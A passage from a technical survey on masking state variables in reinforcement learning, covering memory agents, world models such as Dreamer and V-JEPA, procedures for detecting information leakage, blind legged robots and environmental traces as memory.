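When a memory agent fails, the masked variable may have been unrecoverable, recoverable but not stored, or stored but not used. The mask works only in the first case, and the agent's score alone is not enough to distinguish that case from the other two.

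*Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Farr, Reddi and colleagues, 2026) separated the first two causes by changing only the training method. Its agents learn from each time step as it arrives and then discard it. Because they store no past experience, ordinary backpropagation can reach only one step back. Real-time recurrent learning, an older method, keeps a running record of how each weight has affected the memory so far. This takes about n⁴ calculations per step for a general recurrent network with n units, but for a diagonal linear recurrence the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

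Farr and colleagues used both methods to train the same linear memory to recall a bit after a delay. With one-step backpropagation, the agent's score fell almost to zero for delays longer than 16 steps. With real-time recurrent learning, the score stayed near the maximum for delays of up to 48 steps. Both agents received the same bit at the start, so the difference came entirely from the training method.

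They then tested robot tasks with part of the state masked, comparing their streaming agent with a conventional one that had the same kind of memory but learned from batches of experience. The streaming agent matched the conventional one on position-only HalfCheetah, did better on velocity-only Walker2d and did worse on five of the other six tasks. On position-only Walker2d it learned nothing, while the conventional agent reached a return of about 1,000. A designer who had tested only the streaming agent might have concluded that hiding the velocities made the task impossible.

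Ni and colleagues give an even clearer example, a pendulum with only its angular velocity visible. Their agent with a shared recurrent network failed to learn, while the one with separate networks succeeded. The earlier analysis of the pendulum showed that the angle can be recovered from the history, but whether the agent could use it depended on whether the network was shared.

Success can also depend on the amount and variety of training. *μVLA* tested whether a robot could remember which of five colours it had seen. Trained on this task alone, the model succeeded 16% of the time, no better than guessing. Trained on several memory tasks together, it succeeded 35% of the time. In the largest of Tao and colleagues' mazes, all three kinds of memory agent had trouble because the reward was too rare and hard to find, and an agent that never reaches the goal gets no signal about what to remember.

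An agent can learn badly even when its input contains all the information in the exact belief. In the game with twelve positions, Zhao and colleagues gave one agent the scores from the exact Bayes filter without converting them into probabilities. The scores grew more and more negative as an episode went on, and the agent learned slowly and erratically. When they converted the scores into probabilities, the agent earned the best returns of all.

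A designer can narrow down the cause of a failure by giving the agent the masked variable and training it again with the same settings. If the agent still fails, the problem lies in exploration, tuning or the task itself, and the original run didn't show whether the agent could cope with the mask. If it succeeds, either the histories contain too little information about the variable or the memory was at fault. The designer can check the histories by computing the exact belief where the dynamics are known, or by training a separate network to predict the variable from recorded histories. A probe, which reads the variable out of the agent's memory, can then show whether the agent stored it but failed to use it.

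## Learning a world model that keeps track of unseen objects

When rewards are rare, an agent with memory that learns from reward alone gets little guidance about what to remember. Observations arrive at every step, so an agent can also train its memory by predicting them. If a hidden object affects what comes into view later, a network that keeps track of the object will make better predictions. A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations from the history and planned actions.

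### A guess and a correction

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3, which beat specialised methods on a wide range of tasks with a single set of settings. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model. It has a recurrent state hₜ, which carries information forward from the past, and a code zₜ, which describes the current observation. At each step the model computes

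hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ),

where ~ means that the model draws a value at random from a distribution. First, a recurrent network updates h from the previous state, code and action. The model then guesses the new code before it receives the observation. When the observation oₜ arrives, an encoder produces the corrected code zₜ. The Bayes filter also predicts and then corrects, but it uses known probabilities, while Dreamer has to learn both steps and nothing guarantees that h contains the exact belief.

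Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward rₜ and whether the episode continues, cₜ. Training minimises the sum of three losses, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1:

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])
L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]).

The divergence KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p) measures how far the guess was from the correction. It is 0 when the two agree and grows as the observation becomes more surprising. Training treats anything inside sg as fixed, so L_dyn improves the guesses and L_rep makes the codes easier to guess.

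Reconstructing the current observation takes little memory, because zₜ already describes it. The model learns to remember mainly because of L_dyn, since the guess depends only on hₜ. On the position-only cart, the model can guess the next position well only if hₜ contains something equivalent to the velocity.

The two KL losses have a floor of 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. Below it they stop affecting training, which prevents the model from making its codes so simple that they are trivial to predict. It also means that a small surprise does not train the memory.

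Dreamer's actor receives h and z and learns from imagined sequences of about 16 steps, in which the world model's predictions replace observations. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead. A later version, Dreamer 4, uses a transformer as its world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report that Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, from recorded data alone.

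The variational recurrent model of Han and colleagues also makes a guess and a correction, and it stores the past in an LSTM:

dₜ = LSTM(dₜ₋₁; zₜ, oₜ).

Here oₜ includes the latest reward. Training maximises ln p(oₜ) − KL[q ‖ p], averaged over the codes and summed over time, with no minimum imposed on the KL term. The model never generates imagined experience, and training the policy does not change the model. The meaning of dₜ shifts as the model learns, so Han and colleagues gave the policy two models, one trained in advance and frozen and one that kept learning.

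On velocity-only Hopper and the position-only pendulum, their agents did about as well as agents with the full state, even though the models' predictions of future observations were visibly imperfect. Dreamer depends more on accurate predictions because its actor learns from them.

### A ball behind a screen

Suppose a ball rolls across a table at 50 cm/s and passes behind a screen 1 m wide. A camera takes a picture every 0.1 s, so the ball is missing from about 20 pictures. The ball is equally likely to be red or blue, and the earlier pictures show its colour.

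To predict the ball's return, the model has to store the ball's colour, its speed and either the time since it vanished or a countdown to its reappearance. If someone might lift the screen at any moment, the model must also be able to work out where the ball is now.

While the ball is hidden, every picture shows the same screen, so forgetting the ball does not make the predictions worse. When the ball rolls out, a model that has kept track of the time but forgotten the colour gives the correct colour a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that has forgotten the ball altogether might give a 1% chance to a ball appearing in any one picture, which adds another ln 100, or 4.6 nats. DreamerV3's dynamics loss would therefore train the model to remember the ball but might not train it to remember the colour, since 0.69 is below the floor. The reward prediction loss has no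 floor, and if the agent has to bet on the colour and receives its reward while the ball is still hidden, the model needs the colour to predict that reward.

A picture without a ball can also be informative. Suppose one ball in ten hits an obstacle and stops behind the screen. If the ball has not appeared when expected, a good model keeps it in memory as stopped behind the screen.

The model can safely forget something if no future observation or reward depends on it, given everything else the model has stored and whatever the agent does. If the ball falls down a hole and nothing later depends on its colour, the model can forget the colour. Once the ball has rolled out from behind the screen, the model can forget how long it was hidden. If the ball stops behind the screen and the agent could lift the screen, the model should remember the ball. But if the agent never lifted the screen during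 training, forgetting the ball never made a prediction worse, so the model may not have learned to remember it.

### Predicting the next summary

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, turn this condition into a definition. They consider a sequence of tokens X₁, …, X_T, which could be words, observations or actions. A summary bₜ of the first t tokens is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the future,

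E[f(Xₜ₊₁, …, X_T) | bₜ] = E[f(Xₜ₊₁, …, X_T) | X₁, …, Xₜ].

A belief state in Teoh and colleagues' sense is a summary that only has to predict the future as well as the whole sequence does, so it can leave out the colour of the ball in the hole. A planner's belief would still include the colour because it covers the whole state.

Training a transformer to predict the next token does not guarantee that its latest internal state is a belief state. While the ball is behind the screen, the transformer only has to predict another picture of the screen. When the ball is due to reappear, the transformer can attend to the picture in which it disappeared, so training does not require the transformer to carry that information forward in each new internal state.

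Teoh and colleagues add a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal state hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and the next token. During training, an extra loss penalises the distance between the predicted and actual states. They prove that if the next-state and next-token predictions are both exact, hₜ is a belief state. hₜ gives the probabilities of the next token, and hₜ and that token together give hₜ₊₁, so repeating these two steps gives the probabilities of the whole future.

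They tested the method on random taxi routes through Manhattan, where the model has to keep track of the taxi's location from its turns.

| Test | Next-token training | With next-state prediction | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same intersection | 65% | 71% | 100% |
| Valid route despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 100% |

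Every model always predicted a legal next turn, but even the best one often treated two routes to the same place differently. A model that predicted several tokens ahead also scored 95% with detours, so that gain doesn't require predicting internal states.

### What video models keep of hidden objects

Psychologists test infants for object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring their surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to V-JEPA. This model has an encoder, which turns video into an internal representation, and a predictor, which fills in the representation of missing parts. The paper measures surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual representations of the next frames.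 A model passes if this distance is larger for the impossible video in a pair, so random guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA, trained only on ordinary videos, scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. On questions about object permanence alone, a smaller version scored 86%, 71% and 72%, compared with 51% to 54% for untrained networks. It was not significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The scores are best cases, because the researchers chose the video length that gave each model its highest score on each property. V-JEPA could also process only 3 to 4 seconds of video at a time. On *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark with more complex scenes, most models performed at chance and people were nearly perfect.

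*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested more directly whether the later V-JEPA 2 continues to represent an object once it is hidden. Xie and Alanwar rendered pairs of scenes in which a moving ball either continued or vanished, then hid the region where the two scenes differed. The model's predictor filled in that region, and they checked which scene its output resembled more. For one of the three model sizes, the output was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases just after the ball disappeared, but in none 0.27 s later. A trace of the ball remained in the output, but it was too weak to change which scene the output resembled more.

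For the full 3.5 s after a box closed over the ball, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's representation, with at least 91% accuracy, whether the ball was inside, but after half a second the same kind of classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes. V-JEPA 2 learns by filling in blocks that are missing from every frame of a clip, and Xie and Alanwar suggest that it can often do this from the surroundings in the same frame. If so, its training did little to make it retain information from earlier frames. Their result also depends on how much of the scene is visible. When they also hid 90% of the remaining context, as in the model's original training, one version kept track of the ball for 1.1 s.

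Another 3,000 training steps on scenes with containers made the predictor favour the ball inside the box every time. But when Xie and Alanwar later showed this model that the hidden region was empty, it did not reliably revise its earlier predictions. It had learned a strong assumption that a ball still exists after it disappears from view. The training also raised its IntPhys score from 84% to 93%, but similar training without containers raised the score too, so a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

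Other models generate the missing video itself. Xie and Alanwar found that Cosmos, which predicts video one piece at a time, retained a ball in a stationary box for more than 2 s but not in a moving one. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 video models the first half of an event and asked 20 people to compare the endings the models generated. In one test, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth. In another, a ball was under one of three cups on a turntable. Seedance 2.5's video showed the table turning correctly but the wrong cup being lifted.

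Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on 1.5 million such clips. It came third overall and was the best of the four models that continued a video from its last frame. The raters judged object permanence, natural motion, and agreement with a text description, so the ranking does not measure memory alone. It also does not show whether a model could find the ball, because none of the models had to choose an action.

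### Acting on an object out of sight

The 2023 paper *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* defines object permanence by behaviour, requiring an agent to act as though objects continue to exist when it cannot perceive them. It also warns that some behaviour only looks like object permanence. For example, an agent that walks to wherever it last saw a reward will often find the reward without keeping track of it.

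In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed tasks to rule out such shortcuts. In one, a reward drops into one of several holes and the agent has to go to the right hole. In another, a reward rolls towards one side and the lights go out before it disappears behind a wall, so going to where it was last visible does not work. In the control versions, the reward stays visible. They tested five DreamerV3 agents with different training, 30 children aged four to seven, agents that moved at random, and an agent without memory that followed simple rules.

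In the hole task, the Dreamer agent that did best with visible rewards passed 70% of those trials, but only 6% of the trials with hidden rewards. Random agents passed 9% and 3% respectively. The Dreamer agent had practised only with visible rewards, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop, though another Dreamer agent that had practised some tasks with hidden rewards also passed only 6%. The children passed 74% of all their trials. In the rolling-reward task, the agent without memory passed nearly half the trials with a hidden reward and the best Dreamer agent passed a quarter, so even a fairly high score there does not require memory.

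These Dreamer agents trained for at most 10 million steps, whereas Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) trained agents for 100 million in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through a new maze in each episode, saw only the nine squares around them, and had to keep returning to objects of a named colour. The agents then continued training during each test episode, so that changes to the network's weights could store that maze's layout.

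| World model | Small maze | Small maze, training continues | Large maze | Large maze, training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 121 | 122 | 46 | 185 |
| TWISTER (transformer) | 85 | 114 | 72 | 240 |
| R2I (mostly linear recurrence) | 123 | 123 | 172 | 244 |
| Human player | 126 | – | 201 | – |

DreamerV3's score in the large maze quadrupled from 46 with further training under the same mask. The history therefore contained enough information for a higher score, but the agent had not yet learned to use it. Better predictions may not explain the entire gain, because the actor and critic also kept training.

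An agent can also fail to act on information that its world model has kept. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3-type agents on one task after another. The world model could still predict rewards in the old tasks, but the actor no longer performed those tasks. Training the actor with reinforcement learning inside the unchanged world model did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs, but training it to imitate the best of the model's imagined sequences restored the skill in all three.

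An agent without much memory can also act correctly on something it can no longer observe. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) describes a robot that chose several actions at once, so it could finish a plan based on what it had already observed when the scene changed only briefly. But it failed almost every time it had to remember a cube's colour while the cubes were covered and rearranged.

### Using a world model to test a mask

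A world model is often a better test of a mask than a memory policy when rewards are rare or the designer does not know what future agents will have to do. It learns from every observation and can use recorded histories, so it can learn without finding the reward first. Training a policy and its memory together can also favour information that is useful immediately. *Remember what you did?* (2026) reports that joint training reached a success rate of only 66% in its robot experiments, and attributes this to the memory learning to support the next action rather than to store information for later.

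After training the world model, the designer can freeze it and use a probe to check whether its memory contains the masked variable. If the probe recovers the variable in new episodes more accurately than prior knowledge alone would allow, the history contains information about it. The designer also needs pairs of histories that end with the same view but have different hidden states. For the ball in the box, one history should show someone removing the ball before the box closes. Otherwise the model could succeed by always predicting that a box still contains any ball it has held. Xie and Alanwar found a similar shortcut in a predictor they had trained on clips of a hand closing over a coin. It predicted that the coin would be visible when the hand opened, even if the coin had been removed before the hand closed.

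A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the history may reveal a variable that the model did not need for its predictions, such as the colour of the ball in the hole, or one whose effect on the loss was too small for the model to learn it. Training the model to reconstruct the past as well as predict the future encourages it to keep such information. *BEAC* (Tahara and Matsubara, 2025) used this approach for a robot that had to remove a rock buried in sand, because memories trained without reconstruction tended to omit relevant parts of the history. A designer interested in a particular variable can also train a network to predict it directly from recorded histories, so that learning the variable does not depend on its effect on future observations.

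Poor video predictions do not show that the mask works either, since Han and colleagues' agents controlled their robots well with an imperfect model. If the designer only wants to know whether an agent will use the masked variable in a given task, testing that agent's policy is more direct, because a world model may retain information that the policy never uses.

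## Finding traces of the masked variable in what remains visible

Training a network to predict the masked variable from recorded histories can show that the variable leaks. To repair the mask, the designer must also find which inputs carry the information. That information can be spread so thinly across a history that no single observation seems to contain any.

### Where leakage comes from

Sensors often respond to more than the quantity they are meant to measure. For example, a microphone on the cart would pick up the noise of the wheels, which grows with speed. An agent could use this noise to estimate the masked velocity from a single observation.

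Rewards leak information about the masked variable because designers usually calculate them from the full state. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains walking robots that receive no measurements of the ground's shape. Their reward includes a penalty for stumbling and another that depends on the feet's height above the ground. The robots don't receive the reward as an input, but adding it, as Ni and colleagues did with past rewards on position-only Walker, would restore some of the information that the mask removes.

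An agent can also infer a masked variable by comparing its actions with their results. Suppose the cart's mass is masked and the agent controls the force from its motor. If the agent applies 10 newtons and the cart accelerates at 2 m/s², the mass is 5 kg.

Finally, past events can leave marks in the environment. A cart on a dusty rail leaves a track, and an agent that sees the track can tell where the cart has been without remembering it.

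### The search procedure

The designer records many episodes, storing the true value of the masked variable alongside the agent's observations, actions and rewards. This is easiest in a simulator. The designer then trains one network to predict the variable from a single observation, others to predict it from the last 2, 5, 10 and 50 observations, and a recurrent network to predict it from the whole history.

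If the variable has finitely many values, the network assigns a probability q to each. Its loss L is the average of −log₂ q(true value) over new episodes. Apart from sampling error,

H(M) − L ≤ leakage.

A positive result therefore proves that at least that many bits leak, while a result of zero proves much less. For a continuous variable, a common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

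Comparing scores across window lengths shows which agents the leak helps. On the cart without a microphone, the score would be near zero with one observation and jump with two. With the microphone, it would already be high with one observation, so even a memoryless agent could use the leak.

To find the source, the designer leaves out each input in turn, retrains the network and notes which omission lowers the score most. The designer then removes that input from the agent's observations, or adds noise to it, and repeats the search. Retraining is essential because a network trained with the sound of the wheels is unlikely to learn much from changes in position, so its weights don't show how much those changes would reveal without the microphone.

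Related inputs should be left out together. If two microphones pick up the wheels, leaving out only one changes almost nothing. Inputs can also be uninformative alone but revealing in combination. Suppose one input shows a fresh coin toss at every step, and another shows the same toss if a hidden bit is 0 and the opposite if it is 1. Each input alone looks like a fair coin, but comparing them reveals the bit immediately, so a designer who tested inputs one at a time would keep both.

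The test episodes must be separate from the training episodes. If the variable stays fixed within an episode and steps from that episode appear in both sets, the network can identify the episode and output the value it memorised in training. Planting a weak leak of known size also helps. If the network can't find the planted leak, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none.

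### How weak clues add up

Suppose a hidden bit stays fixed for a whole episode and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At every step, the agent sees another bit that matches the hidden one 60% of the time. One observation provides only 0.03 bits of information about the hidden bit, so 97% of the uncertainty remains.

By Bayes' rule, each reading multiplies the odds of the value it shows by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In logarithms, it adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, to one side. Since 60% of readings support the true value and 40% support the false one, the average gain for the true value is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.405 = 0.081 per reading. Being 99% confident means having odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6. The agent therefore needs about

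4.6 / 0.081 ≈ 57

independent readings on average. The exact figure is slightly higher, because the odds move in steps. The agent needs 12 more readings for one value than for the other, which takes 59 readings on average.

If the visible bit agrees with the masked one with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is small, the agent needs about 0.57/ε² readings. A clue ten times weaker therefore takes a hundred times as many readings. At 51% agreement, the agent needs about 5,700, which a robot taking 50 readings a second collects in under two minutes. This leak may be harder for the designer to detect than for the agent to use. A predictor that sees one reading per episode needs about 10,000 test episodes before an accuracy of 51% is two standard errors above chance.

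The designer therefore has to repeat the search with long windows after each removal. Suppose the agent also had an input that agreed with the hidden bit 90% of the time, and the designer removed it. The best accuracy from one observation falls from 90% to 60%, but the agent can still identify the hidden bit 85% of the time from 25 readings of the remaining input, and 98% of the time from 101 readings.

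The calculation fails if the errors are correlated. Suppose the environment draws a new visible bit only every ten steps. The ten readings in each block then contain no more information than one, so the agent needs about 570 steps instead of 57. An agent that treats the readings as independent will reach 99% confidence once one value is ahead by two blocks. The true odds are then 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, so the agent will be right only 69% of the time. If the environment draws the visible bit only once, watching for longer does not help.

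In between, errors may share a cause, such as a badly calibrated sensor. When averaging n readings whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, the agent gains as much precision as from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readings. This never exceeds 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1 a million readings are worth only ten.

A designer who uses noise to protect a fixed variable should therefore draw the noise once per episode rather than at every step. This would not protect the cart's velocity, because if every position reading is wrong by the same 5 cm, the error cancels when the agent subtracts one reading from another.

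### Robots that walk without cameras

Legged robots are a good practical test of this, because many of them walk without cameras or laser scanners. These "blind" robots rely on proprioception, the sensing of their own bodies. Encoders measure the angles and speeds of the joints, and an inertial sensor measures how the body rotates and accelerates. No sensor directly measures the ground's shape, its friction or the load on the robot's back, but all three affect how the body moves.

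**Terrain.** When a foot comes to rest, the joint angles give its position relative to the body, and the inertial sensor gives the body's tilt. The relative heights of several feet then give the slope of the ground. *Towards Terrain-Aware Safe Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots Using Proprioceptive Sensing* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combined these measurements with readings from simple foot-force sensors. In simulation, the average errors on two slopes were 0.14 and 0.33 degrees. Using the estimated terrain to help estimate the robot's height reduced the height error by 64.8%.

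Information about friction can leak into a legged robot's observations through its own actions. A foot with good grip stays in place while the body moves over it, and *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) explains that legged robots usually detect slipping when this assumption is violated. In *Terrain-Aware Autonomous Planetary Exploration for Exteroceptive-Proprioceptive Mapping with Quadruped Scouts* (2026), the robot registers a slip when both the speed and the position of a standing foot differ from the intended values by more than a threshold.

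A foot that does not slip reveals less. If it pushes sideways with 30% of the force pressing it down and still holds, the friction coefficient is at least 0.3, but it could be 0.4 or 0.9. The robot can't tell which until it pushes harder.

**Load.** A force on a foot produces torques in the leg's joints. *Inferring Soil Friction Angle from Robot Foot-Ground Force Histories* (2026) reverses this relation:

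f = −(Jᵀ)⁻¹τ,

where τ lists the joint torques and J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the foot. For a single joint with a lever of 0.3 m, a torque of 15 newton-metres means a force of 50 newtons. On a robot walking along a sandy path, the estimated vertical force on each foot rose to about half the robot's weight at every step. The estimate is approximate because it ignores the weight and inertia of the legs and the friction in the motors.

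Even a robot without torque readings may be able to infer its joint torques from a single observation. In *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a four-legged robot whose actions set target angles for its joints. Each motor pulls its joint towards the target like a spring, with a torque of 30 newton-metres per radian of error on the real robot. Each observation contains the joint angles and the previous action, so a motionless joint that is 0.1 radians short of its target must be producing about 3 newton-metres.

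Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the force on the robot's body from the last ten observations, which span 0.18 s. In simulation, its average error was between 1.4 and 2.8 newtons for forces of up to 50 newtons. When the researchers put a 5 kg dumbbell, which weighs 49 newtons, on the real robot, the estimate settled at 45.9 newtons. The estimate took about a second to respond, partly because the robot needed time to settle.

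They then compared four controllers in simulation and measured how often the robot stayed upright for 30 s under a steady force.

| Controller | 80 N forwards or backwards | 60 N sideways | 80 N up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95% | 44% | 66% |
| History, not trained to estimate force | 52% | 85% | 69% |
| History, trained to estimate force | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Receives the true force and velocity | 100% | 100% | 84% |

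The mask made almost no difference to survival for the controller trained to estimate the force. The other controller with a history did much worse, and under forward and backward forces it did worse than even the controller without a history. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained each controller only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The estimator recovers the force but not its cause. It does not distinguish a payload from a person pulling on a leash, and terrain or motor behaviour can produce similar readings. A mask could therefore hide who or what is pulling on the robot even if the estimator can still recover the force.

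### From Lee's robot to the 2026 results

*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes how Lee and colleagues trained a blind robot to walk in 2020. They first trained a "teacher" in simulation that received the exact state of the robot and the terrain. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher using only a history of measurements available on the real robot. The student crossed rough ground better than conventional controllers. *Stop to Decide* (2026) describes this kind of walking as mature, with blind robots crossing mud, snow, rubble and stairs.

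Pan and colleagues replaced the two stages with one. Their robot has a recurrent memory. During training, a second network uses this memory to predict the robot's next velocity and body readings and the height of the surrounding ground. Both the prediction errors and the reward train the memory, and the robot does not need the second network after training. They trained several controllers on increasingly difficult slopes, rough ground and stairs with steps up to 25 cm, and recorded the highest average difficulty level each reached.

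| Controller | Terrain level |
|---|---|
| Blind, current observation only | 4.15 |
| Blind, transformer with the last 16 observations | 4.49 |
| Blind, separate estimator with the last 10 observations | 4.82 |
| Blind, recurrent memory trained to predict the ground | 5.54 |
| Recurrent memory, receives a map of ground heights | 5.89 |

By the earlier measure of memory gaps, the best blind controller closed 80% of the gap between the memoryless controller and the one with the map. Some of that gain may come from the recurrent network or the extra training signal. Even the memoryless controller reached 4.15 without a map or stored history.

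### What stays unknown until a foot touches the ground

Pan and colleagues tracked a robot's estimate of the ground's slope as it walked into a flight of stairs. The true slope ahead was about 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. The estimate stayed nearly flat until the first contact. When the left foot hit the first step with a horizontal force of 790 newtons, the estimate rose to 0.175 radians. It overshot to more than 0.5 radians after 0.42 s and moved back towards the true value after about a second, once the foot was standing on the step.

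The memory probably held little information about the stairs before the collision. Flat ground feels the same whether stairs or more flat ground lies ahead, so memory and inference cannot distinguish the two cases by touch alone. After the collision, it took several contacts to determine the shape of the stairs.

The estimate also turned the sharp edges of steps into smooth slopes. Pan and colleagues attribute this to training with squared error, which is lowest on average when the network predicts the mean of the possibilities. If a step is equally likely to be 5 or 15 cm high, such a network predicts 10 cm, a height it may never encounter. A designer searching for leaks should therefore have the network predict probabilities, since an average can hide that only two heights remain possible.

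Some events remain ambiguous even after contact. The robot in *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) retreats when the ground gives way under it. It retreated unnecessarily in at most 10% of trials on any type of terrain. These unnecessary retreats were most common when it walked down steps, perhaps because stepping down and sinking move the feet and body in similar ways.

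Information about terrain can arrive too late to be useful. *StairMaster* (2026) notes that blind robots manage ordinary solid stairs but become unreliable on hollow ones, where a foot can go into a gap. In *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026), a robot with distance sensors on its feet can detect a trench while the foot is still in the air. The blind controller in *LoComposition* (2026) instead held out a front leg to feel the ground. A mask on terrain may hide a gap until the robot steps into it but not afterwards, so the designer has to specify the period during which the agent must not know about the gap.

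A legged robot can also use ground it has already touched to correct its estimate of its own height. Without such corrections, small errors in the estimate add up, as they do when a cart's velocity is the only observation. Maravgakis, Piperakis and Trahanias (2026), in *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion*, store the height of each foothold in a map. When a foot returns to a mapped spot, the robot compares the new height with the stored one and adjusts its estimate. In two simulations with a four-legged robot, the map reduced height error by about 96%. On a recorded 296 m walk through a canyon, the typical position error was 1.06 m, compared with 1.36 m for the best alternative.

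The map does not show the robot's absolute horizontal position or heading, just as velocity readings do not show where the cart started. The map also leaves out ground the robot has not yet walked on.

### The environment as memory

The map is part of the robot's stored summary of its history. A mark on the ground can do a similar job for an agent that stores nothing. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an observation o an artifact if receiving it guarantees that the agent received some other observation o′ earlier:

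P(Oₛ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1, for some time s < t.

Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. Seeing the fold later guarantees that the reader once saw the page unfolded.

Martin and colleagues prove that if a history H contains an artifact, an agent can drop one observation from it without losing any information about the next observation. Call the shorter history H′. The chain rule for mutual information gives

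I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₛ | H′).

The last term is 0 because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines the missing observation Oₛ. The proof requires the artifact to determine both what the earlier observation was and when it occurred. Many real artifacts are less exact, and the theorem does not cover those that only make a particular observation probable.

Martin and colleagues tested an agent that had to find a goal in a grid of 13 × 13 cells. The agent saw an image of the nine cells around it, but its position and the goal were masked. It chose actions from the current image alone, so it was memoryless in the sense used here. The researchers varied the number of learned weights for each action, which they treat as internal memory. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs.

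| What is on the ground | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path that misses the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Fading path left by the agent | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

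An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path received more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights that could not. The smaller agents also saw less of the image, so comparing agents of different sizes mixes the effect of the number of weights with the effect of the smaller view. When agents of the same size are compared, seeing the shortest path helped at every size.

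The first row already leaks the masked position. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black pixels, so even a memoryless agent can learn to recognise where it is if it has enough weights.

The shortest path works more like a signpost than a memory, since the researchers drew it and it shows the way to the goal whatever the agent has done. The path that misses the goal is more revealing because it helped agents with 576 weights as much as the shortest path did. Those agents were probably using it to recognise places, not simply following it.

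Only the fading path records the agent's own past. The environment drew it wherever the agent went and erased it at random, so each pixel lasted roughly 140 steps. The benefit was clearest for agents with 400 weights, whose reward rose from 6,434 to 7,639. Martin and colleagues also report that an agent with 256 weights and a fading path beat one with 400 weights and no path, but this is less impressive than it sounds because, without a path, the agent with 400 weights did slightly worse than the one with 256. The agents could benefit from the path even though they received no reward for leaving it.

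The idea predates these experiments. In 1959, the biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy to explain how termites coordinate their building through traces of earlier work. In 1999, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave reinforcement learning agents an external memory that they could change through their actions. The agents in the grid had no separate memory of this kind, but the floor showed where they had been.

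A mask may therefore fail to limit even an agent without memory. Suppose the cart leaves a trail on its rail that fades after one second, and the agent sees a picture of the rail. A trail 50 cm long means that the cart has been moving at about 50 cm/s, and a memoryless agent can use this to decide when to brake. The trail puts information about earlier positions into the current observation. It helps only with variables that affect the trail, so it would not reveal the temperature of the room.

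A designer can measure this leak with a predictor of the masked variable that receives one observation, provided the recorded episodes contain the marks. Observations from the start of an episode, or from an agent that moves at random, may contain none. The designer should therefore use observations from late in a trained agent's episodes. If the agent receives its previous action, the designer should treat that action as a mark too.

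## Accounting for actions that reveal the variable

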